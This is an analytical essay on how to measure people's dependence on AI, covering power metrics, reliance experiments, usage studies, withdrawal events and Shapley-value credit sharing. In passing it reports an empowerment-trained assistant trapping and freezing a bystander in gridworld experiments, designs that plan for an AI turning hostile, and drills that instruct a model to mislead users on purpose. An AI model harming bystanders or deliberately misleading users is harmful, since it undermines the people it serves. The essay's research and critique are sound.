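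The next axiom is a preference for reliability, which makes each term grow faster than the capability itself. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, illustrates this by comparing a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, the first person has 1² + 1² = 2 effective goals, or one bit. The second has four possible outcomes, each with probability one half, which gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1 effective goal, or zero bits.

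Another axiom requires that delaying everything equally doesn't change the ranking, which leaves only terms of the form C^ζ. The last axiom produces the logarithm. Suppose a woman runs a shop and sings in a choir, and neither activity affects the other. If her goals are combinations such as "the shop makes a profit and I sing the solo at Christmas", the axiom requires her total power to be the sum of her power in the shop and her power in the choir.

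The reliability axiom is the most debatable. Suppose a person has a 0.5 chance of reaching each of two goals. If one chance rises to 0.9 and the other falls to 0.1, the sum of squares rises from 0.50 to 0.82, so her measured power also rises. This makes sense if she will pursue only one goal and can pick the more reliable one, but less sense if she needs both, like a bookkeeper who has to pay the staff and file the tax return.

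The axioms require only that ζ is above 1. Heitzig and Potham propose 2 because they think the scale should be symmetric, with full control and complete randomness equally far from zero. If there are four possible outcomes, each of them a goal, a person who can choose freely among them has 2 bits. If the same outcome occurs whatever she does, she has 0 bits. If all four are equally likely whatever she does, the formula gives (1 − ζ) × 2 bits, which is −2 when ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham also point out that 2 simplifies the mathematical link to channel capacity, but both reasons are about elegance and neither draws on evidence about people.

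### The bookkeeper's power in bits

We can apply the formula to the bookkeeper if we assume that her four goals are the only possible goals and leave out the discount. This is a big simplification, since the approach is meant to include goals she doesn't have. With A, the sum is 0.99² + 0.95² + 0.90² + 0.80² = 3.33, and its logarithm is 1.74 bits.

| Condition | Effective number of goals | Power in bits | Loss in bits |
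|---|---|---|---|
| With A | 3.33 | 1.74 | – |
| A gone, rival B available | 2.96 | 1.57 | 0.17 |
| No AI at all, free to re-plan | 1.23 | 0.30 | 1.44 |
| A gone, current plan kept | 0.14 | −2.84 | 4.57 |

The order is the same as for the average withdrawal loss, but the proportions differ. Without any AI, her average chance of success falls by 48 percent and her effective number of goals by 63 percent. Theffective number falls further because its formula squares each chance, so a 0.40 chance of completing the tax return adds only 0.16.

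Her power under the fixed plan is negative. Heitzig and Potham normally rule this out by requiring every state of the world to fulfil at least one possible goal. The four goals don't meet this requirement, because a month can end with none of them done. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement and accept that power can then fall without limit. If an outage made all four goals impossible, her loss in bits would be infinite. The effective number of goals, which would fall from 3.33 to zero, is a more informative measure for short, severe outages.

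Her loss without any AI also depends on the choice of ζ. It is 0.94 bits if ζ is very close to 1 and 1.74 bits if ζ is 3.

Heitzig and Potham use the same subtraction when they analyse whether a system would let people pause it, but they don't present the difference as a measure of dependence. Unlike empowerment and POWER, their metric can give a negative loss and so detect over-reliance, as long as the model of a person's behaviour includes her habit of following bad advice.

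### Systems that plan for their own failure

An AI system designed to increase human power has a clear incentive to be useful, but much less incentive to keep people able to manage without it. Suppose A improved until the bookkeeper was certain of reaching any of the four goals. Her power would rise to 2 bits, as A's designers intended. But if her power without AI stayed at 0.30 bits, her dependence on AI would also rise, from 1.44 to 1.70 bits.

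Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if it might fail. In one version, the designers include in its world model some chance, at every step, that the system stops working, temporarily or permanently, and does nothing. In a harsher version, the model includes the possibility that the system becomes permanently corrupt and works to minimise human power. Heitzig and Potham also mention including the possibility that the system starts acting at random.

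Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose A can either prepare the bookkeeper's filings, which gives her 1.74 bits of power while A works and 0.30 if it fails, or spend some of its time teaching her, which gives her 1.60 bits while A works and 1.20 if it fails. If A ignores the possibility of failure, it prepares the filings. If it maximizes her average power, it switches to teaching when it assumes the chance of failure is above about 13 percent. Heitzig and Potham's full objective gives extra weight to outcomes in which people have little power, so under that objective A would switch at a lower chance of failure.

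The harsher version covers more than dependence. When A holds the passwords to the firm's bank account, the money is safe if A merely stops working but not if A turns hostile. A system that plans for this possibility therefore has a reason not to hold the passwords.

The proposal takes up only a few lines of an appendix, with no test or worked example. Its effect would depend heavily on the assumed rate of failure. A rate near zero would change nothing, while a high one would lead the system to withhold help that people could safely have used. The designers could also set the rate well above the real one if they wanted people to keep their skills.

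### Who decides what counts as a goal?

A goal-agnostic measure needs a set of goals, and the result depends heavily on how finely those goals are divided. Suppose the firm has twenty employees, and the set counts paying each one as a separate goal instead of counting "run the payroll" once, with the same chances of success for each. The bookkeeper's loss without AI falls from 1.44 to 0.40 bits, because she is good at payroll without AI. If she could instead apply to twenty banks, and each application counted as a separate goal, her loss would be 3.45 bits, even though her abilities are the same in both cases.

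Adding goals unrelated to AI can reduce her measured dependence to almost zero. If the set also contains 96 things she can certainly do with or without AI, such as making tea or walking to the park, her loss falls to 0.03 bits. She still loses 2.1 effective goals, but out of 99 instead of 3.33. This dilution doesn't occur if the goals are combinations, such as "file the tax return and walk to the park", because her power in unrelated matters then adds the same amount to her total with and without AI, and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. It seems odd that her measured dependence should change with whether the analyst combines two goals or lists them separately.

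Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals come in many more variations than others, which leaves room for error and manipulation. One remedy they consider is to abolish the separate set of goals and treat every state in the model of the world as a possible goal. But the result then depends on how detailed the model is. If it records the colour of the spreadsheet, every colour becomes a separate goal. They had rejected single-state goals in their 2025 paper, partly because the results would behave badly whenever someone refined the model.

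Channel capacity has a similar weakness. In an example from *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a robot can push a box but its sensors can't record where the box is, so pushing the box adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to choose explicitly which parts of the future count.

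Defenders can point out that measures over actual goals have the same problem. Counting twenty wage payments separately also lowers the bookkeeper's average withdrawal loss, from 0.435 to 0.15. For actual goals, the solution is to weight each goal by how much she cares about it. Heitzig and Potham mention replacing the plain sum with an average that reflects how likely each goal is, but this again requires a claim about which goals people have.

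A more modest defence is that the measure is useful for comparisons. A figure such as 1.44 bits means little without the set of goals that produced it. But an analyst who fixes the goals and the model in advance can compare two AI systems, or the same firm in two years, and check whether the ranking stays the same under a few other reasonable sets of goals.

### Controls that a person does not understand

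A passenger seated in the cockpit of an airliner has far more outcomes within her reach than she had in the cabin, but she is no more able to get to Lisbon. Empowerment and POWER don't capture this difference because both are calculated as if she knew what every switch does.

Heitzig and Potham's metric can avoid this mistake because it uses a model of what she would actually do. In their example, a person chooses from a menu and is about twenty times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. She picks the right one 53 percent of the time from a menu of 19 options, but only 17 percent of the time from a menu of 100.

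| | Menu of 19 | Menu of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity (bits) | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Heitzig and Potham's metric, ζ = 2 (bits) | 2.4 | 1.5 |

If she loses the longer menu and keeps the shorter one, her power falls by 2.4 bits under the first measure but rises by 0.9 bits under the second. Under the second measure, her power is greatest with a menu of about 19 options and lower with any longer menu.

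Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which someone rewires a control panel so that every button reliably does the wrong thing. They show that the rewiring doesn't change how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens, even though the person now never gets what she wants. Channel capacity doesn't change either, because the buttons still determine the outcome.

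The measures also disagree in less extreme cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated random environments without the irrelevant controls or the rewired panels. Empowerment, the observer's information and Heitzig and Potham's metric were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time. An analyst therefore can't use empowerment as an easy substitute for a measure of goal attainment.

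Taking human limitations into account requires a model of them. Heitzig and Potham warn of "convenient" but inaccurate models that would lead to wishful thinking, particularly about human behaviour. If a company's model assumes that its customers can still do their own accounts, their estimated dependence will be low even if they can't. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest checking against real use by comparing how often people who pursue a goal attain it with how often they would by chance. Usage logs can provide an estimate of the power people have with a system, but they contain much less information about how the same people would manage without it.

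### When one person's gain is another's loss

All three measures apply to one person at a time. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) finds that an assistant that increases one person's power often reduces someone else's. The paper tests this in gridworlds, small simulated floor plans in which figures move from square to square. Each plan contains a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that knows neither person's goal. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a star, and in some plans they must touch a key first. Both can stand on the star at once, so they aren't competing.

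The researchers trained assistants on four goal-agnostic objectives: an estimate of the user's empowerment, the variety of places where the user might end up, the number of squares the user can reach, and the unpredictability of the user's position. None of these objectives included the bystander.

In the first plan, the assistant could push and pull boxes. It learned to free the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander, and it never pulled the box back. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. The bystander lost power in the other three plans too, under all four objectives. In one of these plans, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps at a time, and it did so increasingly often as training went on.

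The researchers then made 110 variations of the first plan by moving the key and the star. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway.

The 106 out of 110 is weaker evidence of how common the problem is than it may seem, because every variation had the same walls and boxes. Yang and colleagues designed the plans by hand, started the user trapped in a corner, and say that the effect requires a bottleneck such as a narrow hallway. Their experiments show that goal-agnostic help can harm bystanders even when people's goals don't conflict, but they don't measure how often this would happen in an office.

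Bottlenecks are easy to find outside a gridworld, though. Suppose the bookkeeper's bank can make only ten loans a month. If A's forecast moves her application from eleventh place to tenth, another firm doesn't get a loan. She depends on A, but the other firm would be better off if A were unavailable. Counting only the losses of A's users would therefore overstate the town's total loss in an outage.

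Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 variations where the bystander had lost out, this assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The method would also be hard to extend to a crowd, since the assistant has to know what actions each person can take.

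Heitzig and Potham combine people's power differently, so that the least powerful count most:

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξ I)

The sum is over people, I is each person's power, and ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. Suppose two people have one bit each, and an AI system raises one to three bits and reduces the other to zero. A plain sum rises from two bits to three, but with ξ = 1, P falls from 0 to −0.17, so the pair would be slightly better off without the system. With ξ = 3, if one person loses their only bit, no gain for up to seven others who have one bit each can make up for it. The weight the analyst gives to the people with the least power can therefore determine whether the same individual losses make a group look dependent on a system or harmed by it.

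## Dependence as seen in behaviour, use and withdrawal

If the bookkeeper forgets to mention her old payroll package, both a list of her plans and a model of her abilities will leave it out. But if A breaks down on the last working day of the month, she may well remember the package and run the payroll with it. Anyone who watches her that day will learn about this fallback. They will also see whether she phones a colleague, tries B or waits for A to come back, which a modeller would have to guess.

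The best argument for measuring what people do is that they have options and make habitual mistakes that nobody would think to include in a list or a model. Much of the evidence is also easy to collect, since companies already keep logs of use and researchers can run an experiment on advice-taking in an afternoon. However, most of it comes from people who still have the AI system.

### Taking and refusing advice

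Many experiments on reliance use a "judge-advisor" design. A participant answers a question alone, sees an AI system's answer, and then gives a final answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for four measures that researchers compute from these answers:

- **Agreement fraction:** the share of all final answers that match the system's.
- **Switch fraction:** the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switches to the system's answer.
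- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the participant was wrong at first and the system was right, the share in which she switches.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the participant was right at first and the system was wrong, the share in which she keeps her answer.

Suppose the bookkeeper has to give each of 100 invoices one of two tax codes. She and A choose the same code for 70 of them, and 65 of those codes are right. On the other 30, A is right 20 times and she is right 10 times. After seeing A's codes, she switches to A's code on 20 of the 30. A is right on 15 of those 20, and she had been right on the other 5.

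| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | (70 + 20) / 100 | 0.90 |
| Switch fraction | 20 / 30 | 0.67 |
| Relative AI reliance | 15 / 20 | 0.75 |
| Relative self-reliance | 5 / 10 | 0.50 |

The agreement fraction makes her look very reliant, but 70 of the 90 matches are codes she had chosen before she saw A's. The other measures avoid this problem because they are calculated only from disagreements.

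To tell whether AI advice changed a person's answer, researchers need the person's unaided first answer, which some experiments never collect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) criticises studies that record only the final answer and count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. If a bookkeeper accepted wrong advice on ten invoices but had already made the same mistake on her own on five of them, these studies would still count all ten as over-reliance.

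The design also helps measure dependence because the first answers show how well she does without A. She gets 75 codes right at first and 85 in the end, so her withdrawal loss is 0.10. None of the four measures gives this figure. For example, suppose A never makes a mistake and two clerks always switch to its answer when they are wrong, so both have a relative AI reliance of 1. If one clerk is wrong at first on 2 invoices in 100 and the other on 60, their withdrawal losses are 0.02 and 0.60.

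Even the 0.10 applies only to a narrow situation, in which she can't ask a colleague or look up the code, and may not try very hard at first if she knows that help is coming. The participants in these experiments are also an odd group to study for dependence, because people who first used a system an hour ago have had no time to reorganise their work around it. Of the 22 experiments in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI.

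### Relying the right amount on the wrong cases

In experiments, people with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. This suggests that they follow the advice too little, but most of their lost performance can come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this conflict by separating how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it.

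They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when the two disagree. For the bookkeeper this is 20/30. They then compare her score with what a perfectly rational person could achieve using the same information. Suppose that 20 of the disputed invoices are domestic, and A is right on 17 of them, while the other 10 are foreign, and A is right on only 3. The comparison needs four scores:

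1. The *rational baseline* is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Always following A gives 20 right codes out of 30.
2. The *rational benchmark* is the score from choosing well case by case. Following A on domestic invoices and herself on foreign ones gives 17 + 7 = 24.
3. The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score available to someone who follows A exactly as often as the bookkeeper does. She follows it 20 times, and the best 20 cases are the domestic invoices, so this is also 24.
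4. Her actual score is 15 + 5 = 20.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the rational benchmark and the rational baseline, which here is 4:

reliance loss = (24 − 24) / 4 = 0

discrimination loss = (24 − 20) / 4 = 1

She follows A exactly as often as she should, but on the wrong invoices. It would help to tell her that A is bad at foreign invoices, but not to tell her to trust A more or to trust it less.

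Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little, and most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have scored higher by always following it.

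The distinction is useful for training staff, but neither loss measures dependence. If the bookkeeper learned to follow A only on domestic invoices, she would get 89 codes right instead of 85. Her unaided score would still be 75, so using A better would raise her withdrawal loss from 0.10 to 0.14, meaning she would depend on it more.

### A dependency ratio that leaves out the person

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a measure that they call the dependency ratio:

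D = quality of the AI alone / quality of the person and the AI together

They suggest that values below 0.5 indicate human-dominated work and values between 0.8 and 1 indicate AI-dominated work. On the 100 invoices, A gets 85 codes right alone and the bookkeeper also gets 85 right with A, so D is 1.

The ratio goes above 1 whenever the pair does worse than the AI would have done alone. If the bookkeeper rejects more of A's good advice and ends up with 80 right codes, D rises to 1.06, although she now follows A less often. Di Santi and Florida interpret values above 1 as a sign that the person and the AI work badly together. They tested the ratio only in a computer simulation, where the AI's quality was a fixed number.

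A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't include how well the person does alone. A bookkeeper who could code 84 invoices correctly without A and one who could code only 10 would have the same D, as long as both got 85 with it. The ratio can also understate dependence. If A can't file a tax return without somebody's login, its quality alone is zero, so D is zero even for a person who could never file the return herself.

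Di Santi and Florida also recommend testing people periodically with the AI switched off, mainly to see whether their skills decline. Such a test measures a person's score without the AI, which the ratio lacks. Subtracting this score from the joint score gives the withdrawal loss without a ratio.

### When the advice is a conversation

Tax codes suit these measures because each invoice has one right answer and the bookkeeper accepts or rejects A's answer. The cash-flow forecast suits them less well because she may exchange forty messages with A, keep its structure, reject two of its assumptions and rewrite the last page. It is then hard to identify her own first answer, or to say which parts of the final forecast came from A.

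*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing a user's draft with the final text, sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph, and tracking how an AI's early suggestions shape later decisions. The comparison would show how much of the text came from A, but not whether she could have written a forecast the bank would accept on her own.

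They also recommend looking at outcomes, such as whether the user reached her goal, which comes closer to measuring dependence. But under one of their suggested definitions, a person over-relies on the AI whenever she relies on it and doesn't get the result she wanted. The bookkeeper's loan application fails one time in five with A but would fail nine times in ten without any AI, so calling those failures with A over-reliance would nearly always be a mistake. An outcome has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise, in conversations as well as invoices.

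### Reliance drills

A reliance drill secretly makes an AI system's output worse to see whether its users notice. Hunter and colleagues compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. They propose roughly the following steps:

1. **Choose the mistake.** It shouldn't be obvious, but it has to make the AI's answer worse than what the user would have produced alone.
2. **Assess the risk.** A surprise drill during normal work is more realistic, while one in a separate training environment is safer. In nuclear command, for example, nobody should ever run a drill on the live system.
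3. **Run the drill.** An investigator edits the AI's answers by hand or gives it hidden instructions to mislead. In one illustration, such instructions led GPT-4o Mini to give a convincing but wrong answer to a question about heart sounds that it normally got right.
4. **Check for harm.** The investigator corrects any mistake that got through, explains the exercise to the user, and watches for damage to morale.
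5. **Respond.** The first response to a failed drill might be a warning. Later ones might be a training course, extra checks or, in extreme cases, removing the AI.

The main example in Hunter and colleagues is a hypothetical in which doctors check AI-drafted emails to patients. If a doctor approves a dangerous draft, someone has to stop the email before it reaches the patient. The paper also warns that staff may become anxious, reject good advice afterwards, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor.

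Published trials of drills in working organisations are hard to find, but laboratory experiments have tested parts of the idea. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) planted errors in AI-written plans and drafts, and scored people as over-reliant when they accepted a faulty draft. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI tool for drawing diagrams that made errors 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. Running many drills on a good system might therefore teach staff to avoid it.

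A drill tests whether people notice mistakes, which is a different skill from doing the work. The bookkeeper may see at once that a forecast shows the rent twice but be unable to write one herself. She may also have stopped checking A's payroll figures months ago because they are always right, though she could run the payroll by hand nine times in ten. She would then pass the drill on forecasting, where she depends on AI most, and fail it on payroll, where she depends on AI least.

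Even failing the drill doesn't necessarily show over-reliance. Suppose the investigator plants a subtle error in the forecast's interest calculation, and she misses it. If her own forecast would have been worse, she was right to use A's, and by Hunter and colleagues' definition she did not over-rely. The investigator therefore has to know her unaided ability to tell whether she over-relied. A more direct test would be to switch A off for an afternoon and see what she gets done.

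### What users write to an assistant

Conversations provide evidence on a much larger scale than experiments do. Sharma and colleagues took their 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model discarded conversations with little relevance to disempowerment, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales, including the one for reliance and dependency. To protect privacy, the researchers worked with ratings and summaries instead of reading the conversations.

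Anthropic reports mild signs of reliance or dependency in about 1 in 150 conversations, moderate signs in about 1 in 450 to 500, and severe signs in 1 in 2,500. In one group of severe cases, people consulted Claude before almost every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first. Some of them worried about message limits and dismissed therapy or their families as unhelpful.

Sharma and colleagues also examined whether the users had other support. Among 3,850 conversations rated moderate or severe, about a quarter came from people whose other support had collapsed, meaning it was absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the others had some human support, with gaps that Claude filled. This part of the study comes closest to measuring dependence because it concerns what support users had besides Claude.

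The rates are harder to interpret. They count conversations, not people, and someone who can't cope without Claude may mention it in only one conversation out of forty. Someone else may write that he can't get through the day without Claude, yet manage perfectly well during an outage.

The initial filter matters even more, because the study discarded purely technical conversations before rating the rest for dependency, and software development makes up about 40 percent of Claude's conversations. The study might never count a programmer who could no longer finish a project without Claude. The same is probably true of a bookkeeper who asks Claude about tax codes but never tells it how much she needs the answers.

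The ratings are decent but coarse. The model came within one level of the human rating more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale, that still allows it to rate a moderate case as severe. The figure of 1 in 2,500 is therefore a fair estimate of how often people express desperate need in a conversation with Claude, but it doesn't measure how many people would fail to reach their goals without Claude.

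Records from a single assistant also don't show what users do after they leave it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports on focus groups with software engineering students, some of whom had lost control of code that AI had written for them. One student, asked about checking the AI's information when stuck, said one of the first things they did was try a different AI model. In the first model's logs, this student would appear to have stopped using AI, though they depended on it as much as before.

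### What users report about themselves

Surveys can cover all of a person's AI use at once. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least once a week. They recruited participants through an internal newsletter for interns and Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of those surveyed, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots.

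The 74 then answered items from published scales of AI dependence and, on average, disagreed with them. The median answer to an item about being unable to bear losing access was "strongly disagree", for them and for everyone else. These scales draw heavily on research on addiction and emotional attachment, whereas the participants described dependence in terms of frequent use, saving time, and handing over their thinking. One said they had completely depended on AI to pass a mathematics class. That student could have a large withdrawal loss that a question about distress wouldn't detect.

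Participants who described themselves as dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week. The two groups' sessions didn't differ significantly in length. The correlation with frequency may show little more than participants applying their own definition, because they partly defined dependence as frequent use. Milton and colleagues didn't test how well anyone would manage without a chatbot, and people may misjudge this about themselves.

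### Taking the system away

Withdrawal provides the most direct evidence of dependence because it lets researchers observe people without access to AI. Governments, technical failures and experimenters have all cut off that access.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked access there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two business days of the block and then recovered, while interest in tools for bypassing the block rose sharply.

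This looks a lot like the bookkeeper's table, with a large loss while plans stay fixed and a small one after people find workarounds. But a later version of the same research, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that the ban briefly raised the quantity and quality of less experienced users' output, and lowered experienced users' productivity on routine tasks. The early figure of one half is therefore weak evidence of how much Italian programmers depended on ChatGPT.

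The ban has other limits as a test. Programmers could still use rival tools such as GitHub Copilot, and anyone with a virtual private network could keep using ChatGPT. At best, the results estimate dependence on ChatGPT alone, in its first months of wide use. Activity on GitHub is also a rough measure of what programmers achieved.

Ordinary outages happen more often and come with less warning. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, so some investors evidently traded less without it. But an investor who waits until the afternoon to trade may lose nothing, and one who would have made a bad trade is better off. Outages are more useful for finding out who stops work than who fails, because most of them end before many deadlines arrive.

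Experimenters can choose which AI tools to withdraw and from whom. In a study of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of them GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, then tested everyone without it. During practice, students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent better than students without AI, but in the exam they scored 17 percent worse. A version of the chatbot that gave hints largely avoided this harm.

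The 17 percent figure compares students who lost the chatbot with students who never had it, so it measures how much less the first group had learned. It is not a withdrawal loss, which would compare the same students' exam results with and without the chatbot on the same day. Both comparisons matter, but a student can have a large withdrawal loss without having learned any less, because the chatbot is very good at mathematics.

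A study of colonoscopies in Poland allows both comparisons. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. From then on, whether doctors used it depended on the date of the examination. The table shows how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

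| Period | AI used | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Most discussion of the study concerned the fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent in unassisted examinations, which may show that doctors lost some of their skill. The withdrawal loss, the difference between the last two rows, is 2.9 percentage points. With samples of this size, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

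The fall over time may have causes other than the AI. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried, and the patients may have been different. The doctors also found fewer adenomas with AI in the later period than without it in the earlier one. This could also be chance, but it is consistent with something besides the AI having changed. The study justifies a randomised trial but does not yet prove that the system made doctors worse.

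Researchers can prepare for withdrawals that companies announce in advance. OpenAI plans to cut off Cursor, a code editor that also offers other companies' models, but hasn't done so yet. A good study would start recording now what programmers finish each week, and compare those who mostly use OpenAI's models with those who don't. It would measure dependence on one supplier rather than on AI in general, because programmers could switch to another model within the editor. Any study of the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, would have the same limitation.

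### Paying people to go without

Economists can study withdrawal without waiting for an outage by asking people how much money they would need to give something up. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered people a choice between keeping a service and being paid to give it up for a set period. Some participants faced a real choice and had to stay off Facebook for a month to collect the money. The median price for that month was between about $38 and $48. In a hypothetical choice, the median price for a year without any search engine was $17,530.

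Collis and Brynjolfsson later used the method for generative AI. They reported in 2025 that American users wanted an average of about $98 to go without it for a month.

The price has the clear strength of reflecting both factors in Emerson's account of dependence, how much people care about their goals and how easily they could reach them some other way. The price gap between Facebook and search engines probably also reflects the difference between losing one service and losing a whole class of services.

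But a price also reflects how much money people have. If the bookkeeper is short of cash, she may accept $50 to go without AI in a quiet month, while a richer colleague with the same skills and goals demands $500. Prices also reflect enjoyment, so a person who chats with an AI for fun may ask a lot to give it up, even if they could still achieve all their goals without it. And someone who has never tried to manage without AI has to guess how hard it would be when naming a price.

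### Why frequent use can go with low dependence

How often people use a tool doesn't show how much they depend on it, because they will choose a tool that is only slightly better than their next best option. Suppose the bookkeeper sends 200 payment reminders a month, and A drafts each one in five minutes while she would need six. She will probably use A all 200 times, but if it disappeared, she would still send every reminder. She depends on A only to the extent that it is better than drafting the reminders herself, which here is a minute per reminder.

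A person can use AI rarely and still depend on it heavily, as with her yearly tax return. She gets little practice at filing it and has little reason to keep a second method ready, so when she needs help, she needs a lot of it.

Frequency matters when small savings add up. Without A, she would spend 200 extra minutes a month on reminders, and she can probably find that time. If each reminder took her ten minutes longer instead of one, she would need more than 33 extra hours, and the payroll might go out late even though she knows how to run it.

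## Which substitutes count

When A disappears, the bookkeeper loses 0.055 if she can use B and 0.435 if she has to work without AI. Her measured dependence is therefore much larger if rival AI systems don't count as substitutes, and the three approaches differ in how they treat them. An analyst who draws up a dependence network has to decide whether to list B as a possible helper. A goal-agnostic measure counts B if the model of the world includes it. In behavioural studies, the answer depends on which tools people lost. Italy's block on ChatGPT left rival tools available, while the Turkish students sat their exam without any AI.

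### One supplier or all of AI

One option is to count every alternative that a person could use, including other AI systems. This suits questions about a single supplier. If the bookkeeper's employer is considering a three-year contract with A's maker, he needs to know what would happen if A became unavailable but everything else remained. Leaving B out would make the bookkeeper look almost eight times as dependent on A as she is.

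The other option is to count only non-AI alternatives: other people, older software and the person's own effort. This suits questions about AI as a whole, such as whether a government could order a halt to all AI systems without delaying people's wages. If all of A's customers moved to B, none of them would be better able to work without AI. Someone with five equally good systems to choose from may not depend on any one of them, but still be unable to manage if all five were unavailable.

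Both options make assumptions that may not hold. Counting every alternative assumes that rivals keep running and have room for new customers. Counting only non-AI alternatives assumes an event that removes all AI at once, and it is hard to name a realistic one. Even if every AI company closed, people could still run the models they had already downloaded.

Measuring dependence on AI as a class also requires defining AI. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes a survey of financial authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Some used an international definition, others had their own, and a few had none. The bookkeeper's old payroll package might use machine learning to flag unusual payments. If the package therefore counts as AI, she loses it too, and her chance of running the payroll falls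 below 0.90.

A more flexible method is to identify groups of systems that might disappear together and calculate the loss for each group. The table assumes that A and B are the only AI systems the bookkeeper could use.

| Systems removed | Average attainment probability | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|
| B only | 0.91 | 0 |
| A only | 0.855 | 0.055 |
| A and B | 0.475 | 0.435 |

If she loses both A and B, her loss is 0.38 greater than the sum of the two separate losses. The separate figures aren't enough to calculate this, because each gives her loss when she still has the other system.

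### Sharing the credit between two systems

Cooperative game theory has a standard way of dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. According to De Luca (2024), in *A mathematical theory of power*, Grossi and Turrini used this branch of game theory and its best-known tool, the Shapley value, to build a general measure of dependence. To compute the Shapley value, one imagines the players arriving one at a time, and credits each with whatever the group gains at that moment:

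contribution of i = v(S and i together) − v(S)

Here S is the group already present when player i arrives, and v is what a group can achieve. A player's Shapley value is that player's average contribution over all possible orders of arrival.

Suppose a person needs one AI system to reach a goal worth 1, and neither she nor the system can achieve anything alone. If A is the only system, she and A can arrive in two orders. Whichever arrives second completes the pair and is credited with the full value of 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each a share of 1/2.

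If B can do the same job as A, there are six orders.

| Order of arrival | Who makes the goal attainable |
|---|---|
| Person, A, B | A |
| Person, B, A | B |
| A, person, B | Person |
| A, B, person | Person |
| B, person, A | Person |
| B, A, person | Person |

The person's share rises to 2/3, while A and B have 1/6 each. She loses nothing if only one of A and B is removed, because the other takes over, but she loses everything if both are removed.

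A's share of 1/6 is too high for a failure of A alone and too low for a failure of both. The second error grows with the number of rivals. With n interchangeable systems, each has a share of 1/(n(n + 1)), and all of them together have 1/(n + 1). With nine systems, AI's combined share is 1/10, although the person would lose everything if all nine disappeared. Anyone who used Shapley values to track a country's dependence on AI might therefore report a steep fall when the only change was that more companies had entered the market.

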